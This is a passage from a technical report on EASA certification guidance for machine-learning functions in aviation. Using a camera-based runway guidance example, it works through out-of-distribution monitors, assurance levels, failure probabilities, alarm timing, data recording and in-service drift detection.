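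The team also needs to keep some cases unused. EASA warns that changing the data or the training after a test may invalidate the test set and require a new, independent one. The same applies to an alarm threshold. If the monitor misses four of 300 cases and the team lowers the threshold until it catches them all, the new result does not support the 1% limit. The team has to test the new threshold on another 300 cases and measure the false alarms again.

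Finally, the applicant has to evaluate the model again in the form that runs on the aircraft's computer. A monitor needs the same repeat test, especially if its score depends on small numerical differences, as ODIN's does.

### The assurance level of the monitor

Under MOC SA-01-1, the applicant assigns assurance levels down to the ML constituent, and may use ARP4754B and its companion on safety assessment, ARP4761, to do so. At first, EASA will not accept level A or B items in a constituent or allow the level of any item there to be reduced. EASA excludes levels A and B because there is little operating experience with the guidance and because MOCs are still missing for some of the hardest objectives that apply at those levels. It intends to revisit the limit as experience grows.

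The ban on reductions removes a common benefit of monitoring. In conventional avionics, an applicant can sometimes develop a complex function less rigorously if an independent monitor, developed to the full level, catches its failures. Applicants can't do this with a learned model. If a wrong runway position would be "hazardous", the model would need level B, and adding a level B range check would not lower that to level C, so EASA would still not accept the function.

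ASTM F3269-17, an industry standard for drones, takes the opposite approach. A trusted monitor watches an untrusted complex function and switches to a trusted recovery function when a safety limit is at risk. EASA had not recognised the standard as an acceptable means of compliance when Cima and colleagues wrote their report, and they raise several objections to it:

- A safe recovery may be the hardest part. A taxiing aircraft can brake, but a runway is a bad place to stop.
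- Switching between functions can introduce new behaviour that is difficult to analyse.
- Even a perfect monitor only detects failures. It does not make the function work.

Cima and colleagues want a high assurance level for the network, the software that filters its outputs over time and the OoD monitor, taken together. In their view, adding an outer monitor could not reduce that level, though future research may find a way to give credit for one.

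The warning against elaborate monitors described earlier applies more to some types than to others. A rule that compares the aircraft's satellite-derived position with the approach cone is far simpler than the runway model, and engineers can test it thoroughly. A detector for snow on the runway markings may be about as hard to build as the model. EASA could therefore reasonably allow credit for position rules first. But no monitor makes the function itself work, and if a monitor rejects as many images as Dario and colleagues' monitors did together, the pilot may have no guidance for much of an approach.

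If a learned monitor needs its own learning assurance, its assurance level can differ from that of the model it monitors. EASA allows constituents of one system to have different levels, so an applicant could develop a fog estimator as a separate constituent from the runway model. An unsupervised detector would still be limited to level D, partly because it may be harder to predict and verify how well such a model generalises.

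EASA suggests a partial workaround. The applicant may label the data afterwards, train a supervised model that mirrors the unsupervised one, and use the supervised model to support some of the objectives. This could work for sorting known conditions into groups. It suits an OoD detector less well, because the team can label as "outside" only the kinds of departure it has collected, and the detector is meant to catch the kinds it hasn't.

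### Independence from the model

In MOC SA-01-9, EASA asks the applicant to verify that the implementation meets the safety requirements, including those on independence. When a design duplicates a function in separate items to improve reliability, the applicant should take particular care to confirm the improvement, for example by checking that the items' errors are uncorrelated. The applicant derives the required separation between the monitor and the model from the safety assessment, as EASA does not prescribe it.

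A small correlation can remove most of the benefit of duplication. Suppose a departure goes unnoticed only if two detectors both miss it, and each misses a share $m$ of 1%. With correlation $\rho$ between their misses, the joint miss rate is

$$m^2 + \rho\,m(1-m)$$

Without correlation, the probability of a joint miss is one in 10,000. With a correlation of 0.1, it is about one in 900, eleven times as high. A test on 1,000 independent cases could easily fail to reveal the difference, because even the correlated pair has a 34% chance of producing no joint miss. With 5,000 cases, that chance falls below 1%.

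Since such large tests are expensive, the applicant should first look for shared causes of failure, such as the same camera, training images or computer. A rule based on satellite position shares fewer of these causes with a camera-based detector.

The monitor can also miss the same departures that cause the model to fail. In the earlier formula $P = qmh$, the applicant therefore has to estimate $h$, the probability that a departure leads to the failure condition, using only the departures that the monitor misses. If the model fails on 30% of all departures but on 90% of the missed ones, using 30% would understate the risk by a factor of three.

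The model can also be wrong less often on the inputs that the monitor misses. In the alteration test by Dario and colleagues, the model was wrong on about 42% of the altered images, averaged over all fifteen conditions, but on only about 30% of those the OoD monitor missed. The 30% figure assumes that errors and misses were unrelated within each condition. The monitor missed mostly mild alterations, though medium frosted blur was an exception.

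### From test results to failure probabilities

Under MOC SA-01-6, the applicant lists the ways in which the ML constituent can fail and evaluates the possible means of detecting each one. For the runway function with a monitor, the list might begin like this:

| Failure | Example | Possible means of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong output inside the domain | Taxiway mistaken for the runway | Comparison with satellite position |
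| Wrong output outside the domain, without an alarm | Snow over the markings | Comparison with satellite position, if the error is large enough |
| Alarm inside the domain | Unusual but permitted lighting | Review of flight records |
| Monitor stops, and its last "valid" result remains | Software hangs | Conventional timer |
| Monitor runs but can no longer raise an alarm | Corrupted threshold | Self-test with a stored night image |

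The last failure is easy to overlook because a working monitor also raises no alarm on most flights. Suppose it occurs once in 10,000 flight hours and only a maintenance check every 1,000 hours reveals it. The fault then lasts 500 hours on average, so the monitor is out of action 5% of the time. That alone would violate a requirement to miss at most 1% of departures from the operational design domain. With a self-test before every two-hour flight, the monitor is out of action only 0.01% of the time.

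Where the safety assessment uses numbers, performance metrics under MOC SA-01-7 should give a conservative estimate of each failure's probability. After 300 cases without a miss, a conservative estimate of the miss rate is therefore 1%, not zero. EASA cites the existing guidance for large aeroplanes as a precedent. Failure rates of ordinary components are often imprecise, and under that guidance, applicants should allow for the uncertainty without compromising safety.

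A metric also has to describe the same event as the failure condition. Suppose the monitor misses 20% of out-of-domain images, and the approach is safe as long as one alarm comes within three seconds, or 30 images. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing all 30 would be

$$0.2^{30} \approx 10^{-21}$$

If the monitor instead misses every image on one approach in five, the chance that an approach has no timely alarm is 20%. The per-image rate is consistent with both results, so the applicant should directly measure the share of approaches without a timely alarm.

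MOC SA-01-8 adds a margin for the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's error on its development data and on new data. EASA gives a formula for this gap that depends on the number of training examples $n$ and the VC dimension $d$, which measures how many different patterns a type of model can fit. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap is below

$$\sqrt{\frac{d\ln(2n/d) + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

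For a network with a VC dimension of one million, guaranteeing a gap of at most one percentage point between the error on training data and the expected error on new data would take about 124 billion training images. EASA accepts that such bounds are often too loose to be useful for large neural networks, and mentions bounds based on test data as an alternative. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 38,000 independent test images give the same one-point margin with a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Both calculations assume that the new data come from the same distribution as the old. They can therefore support a claim about a monitor's false-alarm rate, but they don't bound its error rate on departures of an unknown kind.

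EASA's worked procedure then estimates how the error rate, with its margin, carries over after conventional software processes the model's output, since filtering may reduce the effect of individual errors. The applicant also looks for conditions where errors are unusually high and can restrict the design in them. Doing this for a monitor requires a separate miss rate for each condition, like the model's error rates by brightness band.

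EASA acknowledges in a footnote to SA-01-6 that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is challenging and "subject to further investigation". This is partly because a frozen model, like conventional software, fails only on particular inputs, so its failure probability depends on the chance of meeting them. The applicant can estimate that chance from records for normal approaches, but has no such records for unknown conditions outside the domain, where a precise failure probability would rest largely on judgement.

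### What the MLEAP project offers

MLEAP, the research project from which EASA expects further MOCs, could provide some help with these gaps. The MLEAP consortium (Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis) summarised two years of work in May 2024. Its robustness study included the handling of outliers.

The consortium tested methods on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, with a target of at most 10% wrong words; finding damage in images of aircraft, with a target accuracy of 95%; and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft. The collision-avoidance data consist of a few numbers per case, so the project covered both simple inputs and images. However, none of the tasks involves a camera that guides a landing.

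The MLEAP consortium drew on over 80 references and identified more than fifteen factors that influence the assessment of data completeness and representativeness. It then tested selected assessment methods on small data sets, on larger ones and finally on the aviation tasks. None of the methods isolated even some of these factors, and the consortium found no single method that suits every problem. It describes the information the methods provide as fuzzy and says it needs rigorous expert analysis. The tests on speech data gave no helpful results.

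These findings help an applicant choose tools for checking the data inside the ODD, which is the basis for a false-alarm rate. They also suggest that an assessor should not accept one completeness score from one tool as proof. For data outside the ODD, the most useful part may be a way of sorting disturbances by the level at which they affect an image. Applied to the runway function, it could give a first list of the conditions to test:

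| Level | Possible test condition |
|---|---|
| Pixel | Faulty camera pixels |
| Domain | Snow-covered landscape |
| Object | Runway markings of an unknown design |
| Scene | Aircraft parked across the runway |
| Scenario | Fog that thickens during the approach |

A team that had planned 300 tests of brightness and blur would see that its plan covered only part of the list. The levels don't indicate how common each condition is, so using them broadens the test but doesn't make it representative.

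### Whether to leave the evidence open

EASA has good reason not to prescribe a standard test, because the acceptable miss rate depends on how often an operation leaves the domain and what happens then. In the earlier example, a ban on use around sunset raised the acceptable rate from 1% to 10%. A single figure in the rules would be too strict for some functions and too lax for others. In its 2026 conference paper, EASA argues that evidence should be in proportion to a system's effect on safety and operations, and lists applications as different as crew assistance, air traffic management and predictive maintenance.

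The methods are also immature. Guillaume Soudain, who manages EASA's AI programme, told Aviation Week (*Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility*) that EASA expects some applicants to struggle to meet its provisions on learning assurance and explainability. EASA therefore added a separate step for reducing the remaining risk, and Soudain says this step will evolve.

That step gives an applicant some flexibility on monitoring. EXP-05 is an explainability objective, and EASA lets applicants make up for partial coverage of such objectives by changing the system's architecture. An independent landing aid might therefore compensate for a monitor that can't detect fog. EASA does not allow this for the safety assessment, where the applicant would still have to account for every missed fog bank.

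Case-by-case agreement can also settle the evidence before the expensive tests begin. EASA recommends early, non-binding technical discussions to avoid late surprises in certification.

Open-ended evidence requirements make it hard for applicants to plan. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, a paper from DLR, states that how to achieve EASA's various objectives "remains an open question". For a monitor, the answer can multiply the budget several times. If an authority accepts one combined result, 300 independent cases are enough to support a 1% miss rate. If it wants the same evidence for each of ten conditions, the applicant needs 3,000. The applicant may learn which the authority prefers in a non-binding discussion, but the authority can still change its mind.

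Authorities may also reach different answers. EASA told the Asia-Pacific authorities that it did not expect them to copy its model unchanged, and that cooperation should leave room for national and regional priorities. That flexibility is sensible where traffic and resources differ, but snow affects a runway camera in the same way everywhere. A manufacturer might have to repeat a test if one authority counts images and another counts approaches. Bezzecchi and colleagues argued for joint EASA and FAA pilot projects to avoid duplicate approvals.

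The comments on NPA 2025-07 might show how widely industry shares these concerns, but EASA had not responded to them when Ryan reported in September 2026.

EASA could remove much of the disagreement by standardising how applicants report the evidence and leaving the required rates to each safety assessment. It could ask every applicant to list the conditions tested, count independent approaches, state the confidence level, keep a final test set untouched and report the monitor's misses together with the model's errors. These requests would suit any detection method. They would also prevent two applicants with the same twenty night approaches from claiming very different miss rates, one below 14% and the other below 0.008%.

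## Acting on an alarm and recording it

When the monitor detects an input outside the domain, the system has to stop relying on the model, and the pilot may have to change plans. The right response depends on whether the aircraft has left only the ODD or the wider OD as well.

### Outside the ODD and outside the OD

Under MOC SA-01-3, EASA expects the ML constituent to have functions that maintain the intended behaviour when an input is outside the ODD. Something other than the model then has to produce the output. When an input is outside the OD, EASA considers the system unable to fulfil its intended function. The applicant then needs monitoring, alerts and procedures that keep the operation safe without that function.

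In the running example, every approach is inside the OD but outside the ODD between 5 and 3 miles from the runway. Conventional software could calculate guidance there from the satellite position and a runway database, so the pilot needs no alarm. At night, which is outside both domains, the same software could still calculate a position. But nobody has assessed the system for night landings, so it should remove the guidance and alert the pilot.

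A single "invalid" flag doesn't distinguish leaving the OD from leaving only the ODD. An average brightness of 25 could come from dusk, which is outside the OD, or from a badly exposed camera at midday, which is outside only the ODD. In this example, the time of day shows which is the cause. When the monitor doesn't have enough information to distinguish the two, it is safer to assume that the aircraft has left the OD.

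EASA lets applicants combine these means, so an applicant without a second source of guidance could propose removing the output in both cases. The safety assessment would then have to cover the loss of guidance on approaches the system was supposed to support.

### EASA's visual landing example

Daedalean's visual landing system, one of the use cases in Issue 2, removes its output in response to an alarm. The system serves light aircraft landing on hard-surface runways by day in good visibility. The pilot selects a runway, and the display shows how far the aircraft is to the side of the glide path and above or below it, much as a radio landing aid does. Because the system only adds information, EASA places it at Level 1A.

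One group of the system's functions monitors the rest. These functions check the sensors, the image characteristics and the health of the system, decide whether to enable the output, and signal when the pilot should abandon the landing. When the system detects OoD samples or estimates a high uncertainty, it disables its outputs. EASA presents this as the way the system meets EXP-19, which says the user should get information about unsafe operating conditions in time to take corrective action.

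Disabling the output reliably removes misleading guidance but gives the pilot little information. A blank display could result from two seconds of glare, longer-lasting snow, or a failed computer. Under HF-31, EASA's separate objective for failures, the system should present what went wrong, why, and how it affects the output. An applicant could sensibly treat a departure from the domain the same way.

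The write-up goes from EXP-03 straight to EXP-09, so it doesn't show how the system meets EXP-05. It describes the reaction to an OoD sample, but not which detector finds the sample in flight, at what threshold or with what error rates. The only detector it names is ODIN, which appears under the data objectives as part of a check that the development data are complete and representative. It also omits EXP-18 and SA-03.

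EASA doesn't intend its use cases to be complete, so these gaps aren't evidence that an applicant can't meet the objectives. But the write-up also concludes that the system can fully cover all the explainability objectives and needs no additional protection. It doesn't support that conclusion for monitoring, so an applicant should not copy it.

### An alarm at 300 feet

Suppose the applicant for the runway function has added "markings visible" to the ODD and trained an estimator to check this condition. Distant markings cover too few pixels to judge, so the estimator gives its first result at 300 ft, just under a mile from touchdown. All figures in this example are invented.

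It is a clear morning after a snowfall. The aircraft flies at 140 knots on a 3° glide slope and descends about 12 ft per second. The operator's procedure requires the pilot to decide by 200 ft whether to land, and a pilot takes about three seconds to react to a change on the display. If the condition becomes detectable at height $h_1$, the decision height is $h_2$, the rate of descent is $v$ and the reaction time is $t_r$, the system can take at most

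$$t_{\max} = \frac{h_1 - h_2}{v} - t_r = \frac{300 - 200}{12.4} - 3 \approx 5.1 \text{ seconds}$$

to remove the guidance.

The estimator detects missing markings in 90% of snowy images and raises a false alarm on 1% of normal ones. After a false alarm, the next image has an 80% probability of producing another, so a false alarm lasts at least $k$ images with a probability of $0.8^{k-1}$. At ten images a second, there are about 114 images between 300 ft and the end of the ODD at half a mile.

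| Response | False alerts per 100 normal approaches | Average delay on a snowy approach | Height lost in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the guidance at the first alarm | 21 | 0.1 s | 1 ft |
| Remove it after 15 alarms in a row | 1 | 3.9 s | 48 ft |
| Remove it after 15 alarms in the last 20 images | 1 | 1.7 s | 21 ft |
| Mark it as doubtful at the first alarm, and remove it after 15 in the last 20 | 21 marks, 1 removal | 0.1 s to the mark, 1.7 s to removal | 1 ft, 21 ft |

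Removing the guidance as soon as an alarm starts gives the pilot the most time, but it also removes the guidance wrongly on about one normal approach in five, while the earlier target was one in 100. The average false alarm lasts half a second. If the guidance returns when the alarm ends, it flickers, and if it stays off, the pilot loses it for the rest of the landing. EASA sets no rule for when a disabled output may come back. Close to the ground, the guidance should probably stay off, so that it doesn't reappear after the pilot has begun to climb away.

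Waiting for 15 alarms in a row meets the target for false alarms, but a single missed image restarts the count. If the estimator catches each snowy image with probability $d$, independently of the others, the average wait for $k$ alarms in a row is

$$\frac{1-d^k}{(1-d)\,d^k}$$

images, which is about 39 for $d = 0.9$ and $k = 15$. The average delay of 3.9 seconds is within the limit of 5.1, but on about 23% of snowy approaches the removal would come too late. Counting 15 alarms among the last 20 images tolerates a few misses and reduces that share to well below 1%, with almost no increase in false alarms. Neither rule helps if the estimator consistently fails to recognise the snow on a particular runway.

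Degrading the display gives the pilot an early hint while the system gathers evidence. However, wrong guidance stays visible for another 1.7 seconds on average, and the mark appears on a fifth of normal approaches, so pilots may start to ignore it. They also have one more display state to learn.

Under any of these choices, the guidance was still outside the ODD from the start of the approach. The airport's runway condition report could have revealed the snow before the descent. Alternatively, the display could mark the guidance as unconfirmed until the estimator has detected the markings. This would be more accurate but would make the guidance less useful above 300 ft.

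### Timing, procedures and training

In EXP-19, EASA asks for information "in a timely manner" but sets no time limit. Under EXP-15, the applicant defines when explanations become available, taking into account the urgency of the situation, the user's needs and the effect on the operation. Calculating $t_{\max}$ is one way to turn this guidance into a testable requirement.

EASA distinguishes the warning from the explanation, and sees no need or benefit in explaining in real time when the situation is time-critical. At 300 ft, the display should therefore show only that the guidance is no longer valid. The pilot can call up the reason after landing, which matches EXP-16 on explanations at the user's request. EASA also warns against startling the user, which favours a clear and familiar change on the display. At Level 1A, it relies on existing flight deck design rules and does not ask for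 special explanation functions.

Under EXP-18, the user's training and instructions should include procedures for the possible outputs of the ODD monitor and the confidence monitor. For the runway function, these procedures would cover at least the following cases:

- The system removes the guidance above 200 ft. The pilot continues by eye if the runway is clearly in view, and otherwise goes around.
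- The system removes the guidance below 200 ft, after the pilot has decided to land. The pilot must know in advance whether this alone is a reason to go around.
- The confidence monitor raises an alarm but the ODD monitor does not. The pilot should treat the guidance as invalid, because a familiar image can still produce an uncertain position.
- The pilot sees snow on the runway but neither monitor raises an alarm. The pilot should stop using the guidance, since the monitors may have missed the snow.

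The last case is the hardest to teach, because pilots have to distrust a display that looks normal. EASA uses the term "latent explainability" for what users learn beforehand about how a system works, since this knowledge lets them work out the reasons for its behaviour themselves. For example, a pilot who knows that the developers trained the model on data without snow doesn't need a message in flight saying so.

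In its paper for the Asia-Pacific authorities, EASA argues that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests asking whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. For the runway function, this means testing the assumed three-second reaction time. If pilots in a simulator take six seconds, $t_{\max}$ falls to about two seconds, and even the rule of 15 alarms in 20 images has almost no margin.

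### What the system records

Under EXP-09, the applicant provides the means to record and retrieve the data needed to explain the system's behaviour, and its interactions with the user, after the flight. Under EXP-08, these data include the results of the monitoring of inputs, outputs and confidence. EASA distinguishes three uses:

| Use | Who uses the data | Example | Crash-protected recorder? |
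|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of daily operation | Operator | Frequent alarms at one airport | Not needed |
| Continuous safety assessment | Applicant | Drift of inputs away from the ODD | Not needed |
| Accident investigation | Official investigators | Sequence of events before a crash | Needed on aircraft |

Operators of some large aeroplanes must already run a flight data monitoring programme, which collects and reviews recorded parameters from routine flights. For the first use, they could add the monitor's results to this programme.

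For the first two uses, the records should include the nature, time and severity of each deviation from expected behaviour, the inputs and outputs during it and if possible before it, and trends over longer periods. Recording should start and stop automatically with the system, so if a pilot tired of false alarms switches the runway function off, the recording may stop too, and the record of that flight will contain few alarms. The applicant should log the switch-off as an event, since it may be the best evidence that the false-alarm rate is too high.

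An uncompressed colour image of 512 by 512 pixels takes up about 0.8 megabytes, so the 1,800 images of a three-minute approach take up about 1.4 gigabytes. In the visual landing use case, EASA accepts that a system with limited storage might record only its outputs, or only situations where its uncertainty is high or its position estimate conflicts with other sensors.

Recording only unusual situations is enough to investigate an alarm, but finding drift takes records of normal approaches too, and recording only the outputs leaves out the brightness values. A better compromise is to store three things:

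- For every image, a few numbers such as brightness, sharpness, distance and the monitor's score. Twenty numbers per image take up only about 0.14 megabytes per approach.
- For every approach, at least one full image from close to the runway, whether or not an alarm occurred.
- For every alarm, all the images from 30 seconds before it onwards. The system can keep the latest 30 seconds in temporary memory, which takes about 240 megabytes.

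Objective SA-02 covers the choice of data for the continuous safety assessment. EASA wants data that reveal a gradual loss of safety margin and data that show whether the design assumptions, including those about the ODD, still hold. The means of compliance refers to a list in "MOC EXP-04-2", but Issue 2 has no MOC with that number. The reference is apparently left over from an earlier numbering and should point to MOC EXP-09-2, which EXP-08 cites for the same list.

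### Finding drift when no alarm sounded

Under SA-03, the applicant defines metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods for checking the design assumptions in service. For aircraft, EASA suggests using the existing system of candidate certification maintenance requirements. These are periodic checks that the safety assessment depends on, such as testing for a hidden fault every 1,000 flight hours. A review of the fleet's brightness records could be scheduled in the same way.

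The earlier fleet example, in which the model errs on 4% of dim images and 0.5% of the rest, shows how to choose a threshold. If the share of dim images rises from the expected 10% to $w$, the error rate is

$$e(w) = 0.04\,w + 0.005\,(1-w)$$

If the safety assessment allows an error rate of 1.5%, the dim share may rise to about 29%. With enough flights, the statistical tests described earlier can detect much smaller shifts, but a rise from 10% to 12% would not require action. The threshold for action should be based on the safety assessment, with an allowance for random variation. For an evaluation period of 200 independent approaches, a threshold of 21% is suitable. An operator whose true share is 29% would stay below it in only about 1% of such periods, and one whose true share is 10% would almost never reach it.

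| Element of SA-03 | Example for the runway function |
|---|---|
| Design assumption | 10% of approaches take place in dim light |
| Metric | Share of one operator's approaches with a brightness below 80 |
| Target value | 10% |
| Threshold | 21% |
| Evaluation period | 200 approaches |

The metric has to apply to each operator separately. Suppose ten operators fly equally often, and dim images make up 10% of the total for nine of them and 60% for the tenth. The fleet average is 15%, below the threshold, but the tenth operator's error rate is 2.6%, above the permitted 1.5%. The ODD monitor correctly raises no alarm, because every image is within its limits.

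Crossing the threshold should lead to an investigation. One way EASA anticipates of evaluating the loss of margin is to repeat the initial safety assessment's analysis with the in-service data. For the tenth operator, the applicant might find that the model's errors in dim light are smaller than assumed. If they are not, the operator may have to stop using the function on dark afternoons until the developers improve the model.

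### From a newly found novelty to a new ODD

Input records can reveal drift only in the parameters they include. A novelty that lies inside the ODD as written, because the ODD omits the relevant parameter, will more likely show up in the model's errors. In the visual landing use case, EASA suggests comparing the model's outputs with satellite positions and, where available, a radio landing aid. If the original runway function had no check for markings, a cluster of position errors at two northern airports in January might be the first sign that snow is a problem.

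Several parties then have to act:

| Who | What they do |
|---|---|
| Pilot | Stops using the guidance and reports what happened |
| Operator | Reviews its records, informs the applicant and can suspend use on snowy runways |
| Applicant | Investigates, reports a potentially unsafe condition, and corrects the ODD and the design |
| EASA | Decides whether the condition is unsafe and, if so, issues an airworthiness directive with a deadline |

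Airworthiness directives, which are binding orders to inspect, modify or restrict an aircraft, already apply to conventional equipment. EASA adds Provision ORG-03, under which the organisation runs a continuous safety assessment based on operational data, and ORG-05, under which suppliers, users and other outsiders can report vulnerabilities and risks.

The applicant next adds the missing parameter to the ODD and decides which values to permit. Excluding snow is quicker than permitting it, since the model can stay as it is. Experts still have to review the new definition, and the applicant has to write a requirement for the markings check and test that check. If "markings visible" appears only in the ODD, a snowy runway in clear weather remains inside the OD, and under MOC SA-01-3 the constituent should have another way to provide guidance there. An applicant without such a fallback should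 restrict the OD too, so that pilots know before the approach that they can't use the function.

Including snow in the ODD takes more work. The closest case in EASA's rules on reusing a model is a change of application, which may add parameters to the ODD. In that case, the objectives for data, training, verification and implementation all apply again.

The applicant can use the stored images to estimate how much the discovery matters. Suppose the applicant runs the new markings check on one image from each of 20,000 past approaches, and reviewers confirm that snow covered the markings on 60 of them, or 0.3%. The earlier safety assessment assumed that conditions left the domain on one approach in 500, or 0.2%, so the new cases raise the total to 0.5%. If the other assumptions are unchanged, the monitor may miss at most 0.4% of departures instead of 1%. The applicant has to show that the monitor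 meets this stricter limit or restrict the operation.
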